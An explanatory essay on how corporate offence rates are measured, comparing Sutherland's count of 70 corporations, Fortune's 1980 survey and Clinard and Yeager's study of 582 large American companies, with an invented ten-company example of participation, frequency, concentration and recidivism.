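# How Many Large Corporations Break the Law, and How Concentrated Their Offending Is

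## What corporate offence rates measure

Corporate crime is lawbreaking by companies, or by their officials acting mainly for the company's benefit. It includes price-fixing, accounting fraud, bribery, illegal pollution and unsafe workplaces. Criminologists have counted it since the 1940s, when the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland compiled the legal records of 70 of the largest companies in the United States and found that most of them had broken the law at least once. Later researchers did the same for other companies, periods and kinds of offence.

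Studies of corporate offending seem to disagree about how common it is. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, each with at least five years of data. Offending was common in several of them, but in others most companies had faced no formal action. The reviewers suspect that much of the difference comes from which firms, offences and legal responses the researchers studied, and from gaps in official data. A figure such as "60 per cent of large companies break the law" therefore means little unless the reader knows which acts count as breaking it, which companies were included, how many years the data cover and who recorded the offences.

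### Which acts count

Under the narrow definition, a company has committed a crime only if a criminal court has convicted it. Most criminologists who count corporate offences use a broad definition, which covers any act by a company that the state punishes under administrative, civil or criminal law. Administrative law here means the rules that agencies such as environmental regulators and workplace inspectorates enforce, usually without a trial, through warnings, orders and fines. The civil cases are mostly lawsuits in which a public authority asks a court to make the company pay a penalty or compensation, or stop what it is doing.

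Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, define corporate offending as acts by companies or their officials that criminal, regulatory or civil law forbids and that mainly benefit the company. This excludes an employee who embezzles from the firm. Some forbidden acts go unpunished because nobody detects them, so researchers can count only recorded offences, which are violations that led to action by an agency, a prosecutor or a court.

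Whether offences are defined broadly or narrowly makes a large difference to the answer, because companies rarely end up in criminal court. Regulators handle most of their violations, and civil authorities many of the rest. Sutherland argued that this was because business offenders could influence the administration of justice in their own favour and because legislators had written separate laws for them. If he was right, a count of convictions measures how often prosecutors bring criminal cases and is a rather poor guide to how often companies break rules.

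Simpson and van Rooij call his broad measure an important but controversial legacy, and the criticism has some merit. Many civil cases aim to compensate a victim, and many regulatory actions aim only to bring a company back into compliance, so it is a stretch to treat them all as punishment for a crime. A broad count can also treat a late report the same as a poisoned river. Still, the broad definition is better for measuring how often companies break the law, provided that the researcher also ranks the offences by gravity. It is also more common. Of the 27 studies in Kluin and colleagues' review that followed the same companies over time, 16 drew on criminal, civil and regulatory law, and five used only criminal cases.

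### Ten invented companies

The main measures are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a researcher follows ten companies, A to J, for five years and finds 20 recorded offences, each of which ended in a sanction. The researcher classes an offence as serious if it injured someone or caused a loss of more than a million dollars.

| Company | Plants | Offences | Of these, serious | Years in which it offended | Year of first sanction |
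|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | every year | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| G to J | 70 in all | 0 | 0 | none | none |

Participation is the share of companies with at least one recorded offence in the period. Six of the ten companies have one, so participation is 60 per cent. If only one offence, committed by C, had led to a criminal conviction, participation on the narrow definition would be 10 per cent, even though no company had behaved differently.

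Frequency is the average number of offences per offending company, which here is 20 divided by 6, or about 3.3. It excludes the four companies without offences. Including them would lower the average to 2. Neither average describes a typical company very well, since only A and B committed more than three offences, and A raises the mean.

Severity is how grave the offences are on a stated scale. Here 5 of the 20 offences are serious, and 3 of the 10 companies committed a serious one, so participation in serious offending is 30 per cent, half the overall figure. Company A has the longest record, but C has the gravest. Another researcher might rank offences by the size of the fine and get a different list, so a percentage of "serious violations" is of little use unless the scale is stated.

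Offending is concentrated when a small share of companies commits a large share of the offences. A and B together committed 13 of the 20 offences, or 65 per cent. They are 20 per cent of all the companies but 33 per cent of the offenders. Kluin and colleagues cite a study of 567 Dutch chemical companies in which 11 per cent of the companies committed about 34 per cent of the detected violations, and an Australian study in which a third of the *offending* corporate groups committed 76 per cent of the offences. Because the Dutch percentage is a share of every company in the study and the Australian one is a share of offenders only, we can't tell from these figures which country's offending is more concentrated.

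A company is a repeat offender if it has two or more recorded offences of any kind. A, B, C and D are repeat offenders, and they make up 40 per cent of the companies and 67 per cent of the offenders.

Recidivism is narrower than repeat offending, because it counts only offences that a company commits after an authority has sanctioned it for an earlier one. B does not qualify, because an inspector found all four of its violations on one visit. Nor does C, which committed its three offences before its first sanction. Only A and D offended again after a sanction, so the recidivism rate is 2 out of 6, or 33 per cent. Only recidivism bears on whether sanctions work, but people often confuse it with repeat offending. Simpson and van Rooij, for example, write of "high levels of recidivism" in a count of two years of federal actions against 477 large American manufacturers. Several actions against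 one company within two years show repeat offending, but calling it recidivism requires knowing that a sanction came between the offences.

### The criminal career framework

Most of these measures come from research on individual offenders. In 1986 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the criminologist Alfred Blumstein proposed that researchers describe a person's offending from the first offence to the last, without adopting any theory of its causes. In this approach, any sequence of crimes is a "career", however short. The panel's framework has four dimensions: participation, frequency, crime mix and duration. Concentration describes how unevenly frequency is spread, so it is not a separate dimension. Frequency is very uneven among individuals, and a minority usually commits a disproportionate share of the offences.

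Crime mix covers the types of offence and their severity, including whether offences become more serious over time and whether the offender specialises. Specialisation is a clue to why a company offends. If all nine of A's offences were breaches of water permits, A might simply lack the expertise to run its treatment plants, which a regulator could deal with. If the nine ranged over bribery, wages and product safety, the cause would more likely be the firm's culture or structure. There is little evidence on crime mix, because most of the studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed looked at only one or two types of offence, and only one of those that covered a variety analysed each type separately.

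Duration is the time from the first offence to the last. D's career runs from year 2 to year 5. A's duration is unknown because A offended in the first and last years of the study. Its career may have started long before the study began and may still be going on.

Kluin and colleagues defend applying the idea of a criminal career to companies because many legal systems treat companies as persons who can be liable for violations, organisational researchers have long studied firms as actors that make decisions, and business scholars already have models of how firms are founded, grow and decline. But they think the theory that criminologists use to explain much of the change in individual careers, which is based on social bonds and turning points in a person's life, fits organisations poorly. The criminal career framework works well enough as a set of things to measure, but it does not explain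 why companies offend, and its inventors did not intend it to.

### Denominator, unit and time window

Participation is the share of companies that offend, and deciding which companies to count is as difficult as identifying the offenders. Researchers studying individuals can usually start from a birth cohort or a census, but companies have no equally obvious population. Many of the long-running studies use lists of large public companies such as the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, partly because those companies have to publish their finances. The resulting participation rates describe big listed firms and cannot be applied to the far more numerous small ones. A sample drawn from court files has a participation rate of 100 per cent, because it includes only companies that have offended.

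Populations also shrink during a study as firms merge, fail or drop off the list. If F had gone bankrupt in year 2 and the researcher had kept only the surviving firms, participation would be 5 of 9, or 56 per cent.

The researcher must next decide whether to count individual companies or corporate groups, meaning a parent together with the subsidiaries it controls. Counting groups can raise or lower the participation rate, depending on who owns whom. Suppose that A owns C and E. There are now eight groups, of which four offended, so participation drops from 60 to 50 per cent, while the largest offender's share of all offences rises from 45 to 65 per cent. If A instead owns G and H, two companies with clean records, six of the eight groups offended and participation rises to 75 per cent.

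Counting by plant changes the rate even more. If B's four violations all occurred at one plant and the other 16 offences occurred at 16 other plants, then 17 of the 200 plants have a record, or 8.5 per cent. The choice of unit also matters for real large companies. The Australian study covered 33 parent companies with 1,908 subsidiaries, and most of the offending took place in wholly owned subsidiaries. A researcher who searched the records only for the parents' names would have missed most of it.

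Comparisons between companies of different sizes also depend on whether they use counts or rates. A has the most offences of the ten companies but the lowest rate among the offenders. It has one offence for every ten of its 90 plants, while D has one for every two plants and F has one at its only plant. Kluin and colleagues describe the same pattern in a study of environmental violations by American paper, oil and steel companies, where firms with more facilities had more violations but a lower rate of them. Readers need the count to judge how much harm a company's offences do, and a rate to judge whether big firms are worse at obeying the law.

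Participation rates also depend on the length of the time window. In the example, only two or three of the ten companies offend in any single year, but six offend over five years. A participation rate can hardly fall as the window gets longer, because a company that has offended once stays in the numerator. So a rate over 45 years, the average length of the records Sutherland collected, will look worse than a rate over two years even if the companies behaved identically. Using calendar years adds a smaller distortion, because a burst of violations that runs from December into January counts as two years of offending.

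### Enforcement in the figures

The table counts only offences that an authority discovered. If inspectors visited A every year and never visited G, G's clean record would be no evidence that it obeyed the law. Even where inspections are regular, regulators who discover a serious violation usually return to see whether the company has fixed it, and they may then find more. The two sets of violations are therefore not independent, and Kluin and colleagues conclude that offence counts probably reflect the behaviour of regulators as well as that of companies. A change in the law or in an agency's budget can also change the count even if companies behave the same way. Researchers can correct for part of this, as the Dutch team did by taking the number of inspections into account, but they cannot correct for offences that no authority discovered.

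Offence rates also depend on the stage at which a study counts an action. An opened case resembles an arrest, and a case that ended in a finding against the company resembles a conviction. Opened cases will include some companies that did nothing wrong, while concluded cases leave out guilty companies whose cases the agency dropped. Of the 27 studies that followed the same companies, 11 counted concluded cases, nine counted opened cases and four mixed the two. Two relied on companies' own reports, and the reviewers could not tell what the last one counted.

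The number of offences in a single case can depend on how researchers count them. A price-fixing agreement may go undiscovered for years while firms join and leave. One researcher may count one offence for each firm and another may count one for each year the agreement lasted, so their frequency figures will differ.

These rates also matter outside criminology. Companies are powerful agents that pursue gain, so some have cited the corporate record as evidence of how such agents behave, including whether pursuing gain leads them by default to take power away from people.

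## Sutherland's study of 70 corporations and Fortune's survey of 1,043

Two well-known counts of offending by large American companies gave very different results. In *White Collar Crime Is Organized Crime*, a chapter of his 1949 book *White Collar Crime*, Edwin Sutherland reported that 97.1 per cent of the country's 70 largest industrial and mercantile corporations had two or more legal decisions against them. Fortune (1980) examined 1,043 major corporations and found that 11 per cent had committed at least one major offence since 1970. Both figures can be correct because the counts covered different acts, lengths of time and companies.

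### How Sutherland counted

Sutherland took the 70 largest manufacturing, mining and mercantile corporations in the United States from lists dating from 1929 and 1938. He collected the decisions that courts and administrative commissions had made against each company over its whole life. Simpson (2019), in *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime*, puts the average life covered at about 45 years. Because Sutherland chose companies that were very large near the end of that time, firms that had failed or shrunk along the way were left out.

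The offences listed in the uncut edition of the book (Sutherland, 1983) included restraint of trade (price-fixing and other ways of limiting competition), misleading advertising, rebates, unfair labour practices, and infringement of patents, trademarks and copyrights. They also included financial fraud, breaches of war regulations and some miscellaneous offences. Sutherland also reviewed the records of 15 power and light companies, but they are not among the 70.

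Sutherland found 980 adverse decisions, an average of 14 per company. In Simpson's breakdown, criminal courts made 158 of them (16 per cent), civil courts 298, courts of equity (which issue orders such as injunctions) 129, and administrative commissions 361. These figures add up to 946, which is 34 short of the total. The sociologist Donald Newman, writing about the same data, counted every decision made outside the three kinds of court as administrative, which would raise the commissions' total to 395 without changing the criminal courts' share.

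Sutherland called 68 of the 70 companies (97.1 per cent) "recidivists" because they had two or more adverse decisions. In the terms used here, they are repeat offenders but not necessarily recidivists. The difference matters because he concluded that none of the official procedures had been very effective in reforming the offenders or deterring other businessmen. He may have been right, but a count of companies with two or more decisions can't establish that.

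### Whether the decisions were findings of crime

Galliher and Guess (2008) report in *Two generations of Sutherland's white-collar war crime data and beyond* that, before Sutherland's book came out, the publisher's lawyer insisted on deleting the companies' names. He feared that companies would sue over the word "crime", because most had no criminal conviction. Indiana University also wanted cuts because it feared losing rich business donors.

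In the preface, Sutherland gave other reasons for omitting the names. He said that scientific writers often conceal the identity of living offenders, and that naming companies would distract from his aim of developing a theory of criminal behaviour. He admitted a drawback, which was that he also had to leave out citations to the decisions because they would have revealed the companies, so readers could not check his classification case by case. The names first appeared in print in the 1983 edition.

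The best-known objection to Sutherland's count came from the criminologist Paul Tappan in his 1947 article "Who Is the Criminal?". Tappan argued that a white-collar crime has occurred only when the procedures of criminal law have identified it. Those procedures require, among other things, deliberate intent and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, standards that commissions and civil courts do not apply. By his test, 822 of Sutherland's 980 decisions were not findings of crime.

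In *White-Collar Crime* (1958), Newman also quotes at length a wider worry of Tappan's, that a vague definition of crime lets a judge, an administrator or a sociologist call anyone he disapproves of a criminal. Newman illustrates the problem of intent with a manufacturer who sells adulterated food and could in principle go to prison under federal law even if the adulteration was an honest mistake. The example supports Tappan's complaint that such offences differ from burglary, but it also weakens his test, because this manufacturer would be convicted without criminal intent.

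The sociologist Ernest Burgess raised different objections in 1950, in a comment on a study of the wholesale meat trade in Detroit. He pointed out that the offenders did not think of themselves as criminals, that the laws in question had suddenly made lawful acts criminal, and that churches, schools and the press made no organised effort to condemn the violations. He added that if everyone who broke a traffic rule or health ordinance counted as a criminal, criminals would greatly outnumber everyone else.

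Sutherland had set out most of his reply before either man wrote. In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, Sutherland (1945) analysed 547 decisions against the 70 corporations under laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and infringement of patents, copyrights and trademarks. Criminal courts had made only 49 of these decisions, or 9 per cent. He accepted that the rest could measure criminal behaviour only if he could show that they, too, were findings of crime.

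Sutherland started from the two things that legal scholars generally require of a crime, a legal description of the act as socially injurious and a legal penalty for it. The description was easy to establish, since the statutes call the acts crimes, misdemeanours, unfair practices, discrimination or infringements. To establish the penalty, he had to go through the laws one at a time.

His strongest example was the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, which made violations a misdemeanour. The government could prosecute, or ask a court for an injunction and have the company punished for contempt if it disobeyed. Injured parties could sue for three times their losses, and Sutherland treated the excess over the actual loss as a penalty. All three routes depended on a finding that the company had broken a criminal statute, so he regarded a civil court's finding as equally good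 evidence of crime as a criminal court's.

The Federal Trade Commission, which dealt with most false advertising and many antitrust cases, had milder tools. It could accept a company's promise to stop or order the company to stop. If the company disobeyed, the Commission could ask a court for an injunction, and only breaking the injunction was contempt. A 1938 amendment added a civil fine for violating a final order. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on employers' conduct towards unions, also had to go to court before anyone could be punished for defying its orders.

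Sutherland counted these decisions as well because he considered an act criminal if the law makes it punishable, whether or not anyone punishes it. A thief put on probation has still committed larceny. He discarded 74 infringement decisions as inconclusive, though he suspected that many involved wilful violations, and kept four others in which the court had awarded extra damages. That left 473 of the 547 decisions, or 86 per cent, as findings of crime.

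The argument works well for the Sherman Act and less well for the Commission and the Board. A thief on probation is serving a sentence for the theft, but a company that obeyed its first order to stop typically faced no fine for what it had already done. Sutherland anticipated this objection and called it specious, because the legislators had made the injunction, with its penalty, part of the procedure for enforcing the law. His answer was stronger for the antitrust cases, since he could point out that the government might have brought a large proportion of them under the Sherman Act instead.

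Sutherland replied to objections about intent that ordinary criminal law had already given up its strict rules for some offences. In many states, a court could imprison someone for bigamy or for passing bad cheques without proof of intent, without the presumption of innocence, or without either. He also thought that agencies mostly pursued clear cases. Each year the Federal Trade Commission examined several hundred thousand advertisements, judged about 50,000 of them probably false and picked out about 1,500 as patently false. In the 1949 book he conceded that corporations sometimes break the law inadvertently but held that a substantial portion of their violations were deliberate. He based this on examples and on how businessmen spoke about the law, so the 980 decisions do not divide cleanly into deliberate and accidental violations.

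Sutherland answered Burgess's point about self-image as well. In *White Collar Crime Is Organized Crime* he observed that many prisoners also say they are not really criminals, but they are still counted in the statistics.

Sutherland's most useful evidence concerned how the government chose between criminal and other proceedings. Between 1890 and 1929 the Department of Justice won 438 actions under the Sherman Act. Criminal prosecutions made up 27 per cent of the actions against businesses and their associations and 71 per cent of those against trade unions. Favouritism need not explain the whole gap, since unions and companies may have broken the law in different ways. But the same statute covered both, so the choice of court evidently depended on more than its wording. Sutherland also noted that presidents with a reputation for friendliness to business, such as Harding and Coolidge, had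 seldom used criminal prosecution under the act. A count of convictions alone would therefore vary with the policy of the president in office.

Later figures suggest that such a count would now miss even more. Simpson describes a database of 10,812 federal cases brought against companies in the Standard & Poor's 3000, a list of large and medium-sized American firms, from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s. Fewer than 5 per cent were criminal. The share was 17 per cent for accounting and bribery cases but about half of one per cent for environmental and anti-competitive cases, although the law allows criminal prosecution for these too. The comparison with Sutherland is loose, since he counted decisions and this database counts cases brought.

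Tappan was right that 980 adverse decisions are not 980 proven crimes, but Sutherland was also right that the 158 criminal decisions alone are a poor measure of how often large companies break the law. It seems best to count all 980 as recorded offences without claiming that each one proves a criminal act.

Burgess's remark about numbers is harder to answer. If a definition is so broad that nearly every company qualifies, only the frequency and severity of offending can distinguish bad companies from ordinary ones. The 97.1 per cent figure hides wide variation. In the 1983 edition, 31 of the 70 corporations had between 13 and 50 decisions each, with the meat-packers Armour and Swift at the top, while Pittsburgh Coal had one.

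### Fortune's survey

*How Lawless Are Big Companies?* (Ross, 1980) reported Fortune's survey in the issue of 1 December 1980. The survey covered only five crimes: bribery, criminal fraud, illegal political contributions, tax evasion and criminal antitrust violations. It left out labour practices, patents and misleading advertisements, which had supplied many of Sutherland's decisions. It covered the years since 1970, and the offences it lists date from 1970 to 1979.

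A company counted as an offender if it was convicted on federal criminal charges or agreed to a consent decree. In a consent decree, the company typically neither admits nor denies what it is accused of but agrees not to do it in future. Ross also counted similar settlements with administrative agencies. By these rules, 117 of the 1,043 corporations, or 11 per cent, had at least one major offence. Some had more than one, so the total number of offences was higher.

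Because the 11 per cent counts consent decrees, it is not a conviction rate, although the word "crimes" suggests one. Tappan would have excluded the decrees, but Sutherland counted them and was sceptical of companies that used them to claim innocence. His example was a group of meat-packers who accepted a decree in an antitrust case in 1921, saying that they had not knowingly broken any law and merely wished to co-operate with the government. They then spent most of the next ten years fighting to change its terms.

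Including settlements is reasonable for a survey of large companies, which have the money to negotiate and good reasons to avoid a trial. However, some of the 117 companies might have been acquitted if they had gone to court. The survey also leaves out companies convicted only under state law. Ross's rule is best understood as a compromise that strictly limited the kinds of offence counted but was fairly relaxed about proof.

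Sutherland believed that many kinds of violation were industry-wide, meaning that practically all the firms in an industry committed them. Ross concluded in Fortune that corrupt practices were not endemic to business in general but seemed endemic to certain situations and industries. One example was the beer and liquor trade, where regulation restricted normal sales techniques and companies gave retailers illegal rebates and free merchandise to promote their products. Ross left open whether corporate crime was increasing.

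### From "nearly all" to "one in nine"

| | Sutherland | Ross |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 70 largest in manufacturing, mining and trade | 1,043 major corporations |
| Period | Life of each company, about 45 years on average | 1970 to 1979 |
| Offences | Eight broad categories, from price-fixing to patent infringement | Five crimes |
| What counts as a record | Any adverse decision by a court or commission | Federal conviction, consent decree or similar settlement |
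| Companies with at least one | 70 (100 per cent) | 117 (11 per cent) |
| Companies with two or more | 68 (97 per cent) | Some |

The two headline percentages use different thresholds. Sutherland's 97.1 per cent is the share of companies with two or more decisions, and Ross's 11 per cent is the share with one or more. In his 1945 article, Sutherland reported that all 70 companies had at least one decision, even counting only the four kinds of law he examined there. The figure comparable to Ross's is therefore 100 per cent, so the gap is slightly larger than it first appears.

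Much of the difference between the two counts comes from the offences they include. If, over some years, a company lost a patent suit, was ordered to stop advertising a worthless remedy and had to reinstate workers it had dismissed for joining a union, Sutherland would record three adverse decisions and call the company a recidivist. Ross would record nothing, because none of this conduct falls under the five crimes Fortune's survey covered, though it may have done real harm to workers and customers.

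The kind of proceeding also affects how many companies count as offenders. Criminal courts made 49 of the 547 decisions in the 1945 article, so at most 49 of the 70 companies, or 70 per cent, could have had a criminal record under the four laws. Counting only criminal court decisions would therefore have removed at least 21 companies without any change in the sample or period. Ross's rule is looser because it includes settlements, so the effect on his count would have been smaller.

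A rough calculation shows how much the length of the period matters. In the 1970s, 88.8 per cent of Ross's 1,043 companies had a clean record. If they had gone on offending at the same rate for 45 years, or 4.5 decades, and every company had the same chance of offending in each decade, the share with a clean record would be 0.888 raised to the power of 4.5, or about 59 per cent. About 41 per cent would have offended at least once.

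That is nearly four times the published rate but still far short of 100 percent. It is also probably too high, since companies are unlikely to be equally prone to offend. If some are much more prone than others, later decades mostly add offences by companies that already have a record, so the share of companies with a record grows more slowly. A longer window therefore explains only part of the difference between the surveys.

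The count also depends on which years a study covers. Sutherland found that 63 per cent of the 547 decisions fell between 1935 and 1943. That is about 345 decisions in nine years, against about 200 in the other three decades or so of the companies' lives, so the yearly rate was roughly six times as high in the later period. It is unlikely that the companies began breaking the law six times as often.

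Nearly two-thirds of the decisions came in 1935 or later, which was less than a quarter of the period Sutherland studied. This is partly because Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935, so no company could have broken it earlier. Sutherland's own explanation was that the Depression had cost businessmen their prestige, and that the government responded with new laws, several times as much money for enforcement and officials chosen for their vigour.

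The last large difference is the size of the companies. Sutherland studied the very largest corporations, while Ross included much smaller ones. Kluin and colleagues note that offending may be more common among larger firms, and the largest corporations also have more employees, markets and subsidiaries in which offences can occur.

Adding smaller companies to a sample can sharply lower the share that offended, even if the largest companies offend as much as before. Ross's total of 117 offenders is consistent with all of the 70 largest corporations having offended, along with fewer than 5 per cent of the other 973. It is equally consistent with the largest firms being no worse than the rest. The overall rate is 11 per cent in both cases, so it can't be applied to the 70 largest companies without a breakdown by size.

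The effects of these differences overlap, so no exact share of the gap can be assigned to each. For example, a longer period adds more offenders when the list of offences is broad, and large companies attract more of the regulatory cases that only Sutherland counted. American law and its enforcement also changed between the 1940s and the 1970s.

Ross's figure is a much better guide to how likely a large company is to commit a serious offence within a decade, although it depends on his view of what is serious. His list omits pollution and dangerous workplaces, for instance, which can kill people. Sutherland's figure is more useful for judging whether any very large company gets through several decades without an adverse ruling of some kind, and on his evidence none of the 70 did.

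Neither count covers a broad list of offences over a short period, which would help to separate the effect of which offences are counted from the effect of how many years are covered. The sociologists Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager made such a count from federal actions against large companies in 1975 and 1976.

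## Clinard and Yeager's study of the largest American corporations

Marshall Clinard, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, directed the study, and Peter Yeager was his senior research assistant. Their team used a grant of about $248,000 from the US Department of Justice to compile the actions that 24 federal agencies took against 582 of the country's largest companies in 1975 and 1976. They published the results in a government report in October 1979 and then in a book, *Corporate Crime* (Clinard and Yeager, 1980).

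Federal agencies opened at least one case against 60 per cent of the companies in those two years. By comparison, Sutherland found adverse decisions against all 70 of his companies over their whole lives, and Fortune's rate was 11 per cent over a decade. Like Sutherland, Clinard and Yeager counted violations of administrative, civil and criminal law.

### Companies, agencies and sources

Clinard and Yeager (1984) describe the population of their archived data set, *Illegal Corporate Behavior, 1975-1976*, as the 582 largest publicly owned corporations in the United States outside banking, insurance, transport, communications and utilities. They left out those sectors because the companies in them need licences or face strict regulation. Of the 582 corporations, 477 were manufacturers, 66 retailers, 21 service companies and 18 wholesalers. Their 1975 sales ranged from $300 million to more than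 $45 billion.

The team had started with 620 companies from lists in Fortune and Business Week. It dropped 38, more than half because they had not been independent parent companies for the full two years. The 620 also controlled an estimated 9,000 wholly owned American subsidiaries, too many to trace, so the team collected data on only the 101 largest and used them mainly for comparison with the parents. The published rates therefore describe parent companies and leave out most of what their subsidiaries did. In the Australian study mentioned earlier, wholly owned subsidiaries accounted for most of the offending, so rates for whole corporate groups would probably have been higher.

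The researchers used four main sources:

1. Records that they obtained from the federal agencies.
2. Law reporting services, which publish decisions for lawyers and businesses.
3. The companies' own annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which include a section on legal proceedings.
4. A computer search of abstracts from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and trade journals.

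None of the sources was complete. One agency sent more than a thousand photocopied orders, which the team had to search for company names. The mine safety agency listed its cases by mine and not by owner, so the team could not use them. The team had expected the annual reports to be fairly full, but they supplied information on only 7 per cent of the cases. Companies had to describe only "material" proceedings, and for most kinds of case they could omit a claim for damages worth less than a tenth of their current assets. Those assets averaged $595 million, so a company of average size could leave out a claim for $59 million. The researchers wrote to 35 companies for details, but only ten replied, and only one of those supplied information in a useful form.

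Clinard and Yeager counted cases. They counted one case if several authorities took action against a company over the same facts, and four cases if the government charged four companies with fixing prices together. They also recorded up to five separate violations within each case. For example, a company that left a machine unguarded and also failed to notice that workers had removed the guards from a conveyor would have one case with two violations.

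The researchers called every case that an agency opened a "violation", although some might have ended without a finding against the company. This may not have mattered much, because they knew of only 33 dismissals among the 1,553 cases that agencies opened against parent companies in the two years, or about 2 per cent. Some cases may still have been undecided, however.

Missing cases are a bigger problem. In the summary of their report, the researchers estimated that they had missed at least a third of the government's actions, but in a later chapter they wrote that the undercount might be as high as a quarter to a third, which makes a third the upper limit. If they missed a third, the true number of cases would be about 2,330.

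Coverage also varied by type of case. The federal tax authority kept its penalties confidential, so the study counted tax cases only if they reached court. The team did not request data on the environmental agency's administrative actions on water pollution. It found 152 state actions, 45 local actions and 168 lawsuits by other large companies, but it excluded all state, local and private cases because its information on them was too incomplete.

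### Serious, moderate and minor

The researchers graded each case as serious, moderate or minor based on the violation itself rather than the penalty, because even a warning letter could follow a serious violation. For three agencies they could use official grades. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, divided recalls by whether the product was likely to cause death or serious harm, temporary harm or no harm. Oil and chemical spills counted as serious above 100,000 gallons, moderate from 50,000 to 100,000 and minor from 500 to 50,000. The researchers ignored smaller spills.

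For the other agencies, two or more members of the team discussed the cases and graded them by such things as:

- whether the company knew it was breaking the law or had committed the same violation before
- how long the violation lasted and how much of the company it involved
- how much money consumers, competitors or the government lost
- whether unsafe products reached the public in large numbers
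- whether the company refused to put things right, for instance by recalling a product

Clinard and Yeager always graded failures to file reports or keep records as minor. They never graded an antitrust case as minor, and they always graded price-fixing as serious. In marginal cases they chose the grade that favoured the company.

Some of the results look odd. A spill of 49,000 gallons ranked below a misleading advertising campaign, which was graded moderate. A more important weakness is that repetition raises a violation's grade, so a company with many violations would tend to have graver ones, even if each did no more harm than another company's single violation. The scale is therefore unsuitable for testing whether frequent offenders commit worse offences. It is still useful for removing paperwork violations from the count, which is mainly how the researchers used it. They accepted that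 some readers would disagree with their grades but thought a study without grades would be worse.

### What the agencies recorded

The table shows the violations, up to five per case, in the cases that agencies opened against the 582 parent companies.

| Type of violation | Examples | Companies with at least one | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Unsafe, contaminated or mislabelled products | 136 | 661 |
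| Environmental | Spills, air pollution | 130 | 508 |
| Labour | Discrimination, measures against unions, unsafe workplaces | 138 | 325 |
| Administrative | Ignored orders, missing reports | 104 | 179 |
| Financial | Concealed payments, overcharging, false accounts | 36 | 88 |
| Unfair trade | Price-fixing, illegal mergers, false advertising | 69 | 83 |
| Other | | 14 | 16 |
| All | | 350 | 1,860 |

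Two narrow categories, spills (275, by 55 companies) and mechanical hazards (235, by 36 companies), supplied more than a quarter of the total. The team took vehicle defects from an annual list of safety recalls, and the law required manufacturers to report their own defects to the government. The Coast Guard fined companies for every spill, however small. A recall or a spill is weaker evidence than a price-fixing agreement that a company chose to break the law, although some of these companies were surely careless and a defective brake can kill people.

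The table also helps explain why Fortune's participation rate was so much lower. The categories in the 1979 report closest to Fortune's five crimes are price-fixing (26 companies), illegal payments (12), fraud (4) and tax violations (3). Allowing for overlap, these include at most 45 companies, or 8 per cent of the 582, compared with 60 per cent for all categories. The match is rough, since these were opened cases and not all of them were criminal. But because both percentages cover the same companies and the same two years, the choice of offences accounts for a large part of the gap between a broad count and a narrow one, whatever the length of the study.

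The share of companies with a case depends less on whether minor cases are counted than on which offences are included. Of the 582 companies, 265 (46 per cent) had at least one serious or moderate case. Among the 477 manufacturers, 300 (63 per cent) had at least one case of any kind, and 222 (47 per cent) had at least one serious or moderate case.

The 300 manufacturers with at least one case opened against them had an average of 4.8 cases, and the average across all 477 manufacturers was 3.0. The report also includes enforcement actions, such as warnings, orders and fines, that agencies completed in 1975 and 1976. Companies with at least one completed action had an average of 4.2. The completed actions only partly overlap with the opened cases, because some of the actions had begun before 1975 and some cases opened in 1976 ended later.

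More than 40 per cent of the manufacturers had two or more cases, and about a quarter had two or more serious or moderate ones. Agencies opened five or more cases against 83 manufacturers (17.4 per cent) and five or more serious or moderate cases against 32 (6.7 per cent). One company had 62 cases. These figures measure repeat offending, not recidivism.

Most of the sanctions were mild. More than 85 per cent were administrative, and agencies issued twice as many warnings as any other kind of sanction. More than 80 per cent of the fines were for $5,000 or less, and fewer than 1 per cent were for more than $1 million. Many of the cases concerned paperwork or small spills, so the low fines do not by themselves show that agencies were lenient towards serious offences. Courts convicted 56 executives of the parent companies and their large subsidiaries. Sixteen went to prison, for a total of 597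 days, and two men who received six months each accounted for 360 of those days.

### Large companies and three industries

The researchers divided the companies into small, medium and large, though even the small ones had sales of at least $300 million. Large companies made up fewer than half of the total but had more than 70 per cent of the cases and more than two-thirds of the serious or moderate ones. On average, a large company therefore had at least 2.3 times as many cases as a small or medium one. Large manufacturers averaged 5.1 violations each, 3.0 of them serious or moderate.

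These are counts, so they do not show that large companies were worse at obeying the law. Clinard and Yeager repeated part of their analysis using violations per $100 million of sales. This rate is still imperfect because a refinery and a clothing maker with the same sales need very different numbers of permits.

Motor vehicle, drug and oil refining companies accounted for almost half of all the violations and four in ten of the serious or moderate ones. About 90 per cent of the companies in these three industries had at least one violation, and 80 per cent had a serious or moderate one. Agencies took about three times as many enforcement actions against them as expected from their number in the sample.

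Part of this ranking may reflect how easy each industry's violations were to find. The Coast Guard gave the researchers the most complete data of any agency, a full computer print-out of spills, and spills are a particular risk for companies that move oil. Vehicle and drug recalls also appeared on published lists. Mining violations, most tax penalties and many labour cases were much harder to find. An industry whose typical offence was easy to look up would have a longer record than one that broke the law just as often but whose offences were harder to find.

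In a new introduction to a later edition of the book, Clinard again described pharmaceuticals as the industry with the most corporate violations, so its ranking does not rest on the 1979 data alone.

### Thirteen per cent of the violators

Among the manufacturers in this study, 13 per cent of the violators committed about half of all the violations. The figure is often repeated without mentioning that it applies only to manufacturers.

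The figures come from a short passage on companies with ten or more cases. The 38 such companies, all manufacturers, committed 892 of the 1,724 violations by manufacturers, or 51.7 per cent. Their share of companies depends on which companies are counted. They were 12.7 per cent of the 300 manufacturers with a record, which is the source of the 13 per cent figure, and 8 per cent of all 477 manufacturers. When other kinds of company are included, they were 11 per cent of the 350 offenders and committed 48 per cent of the violations.

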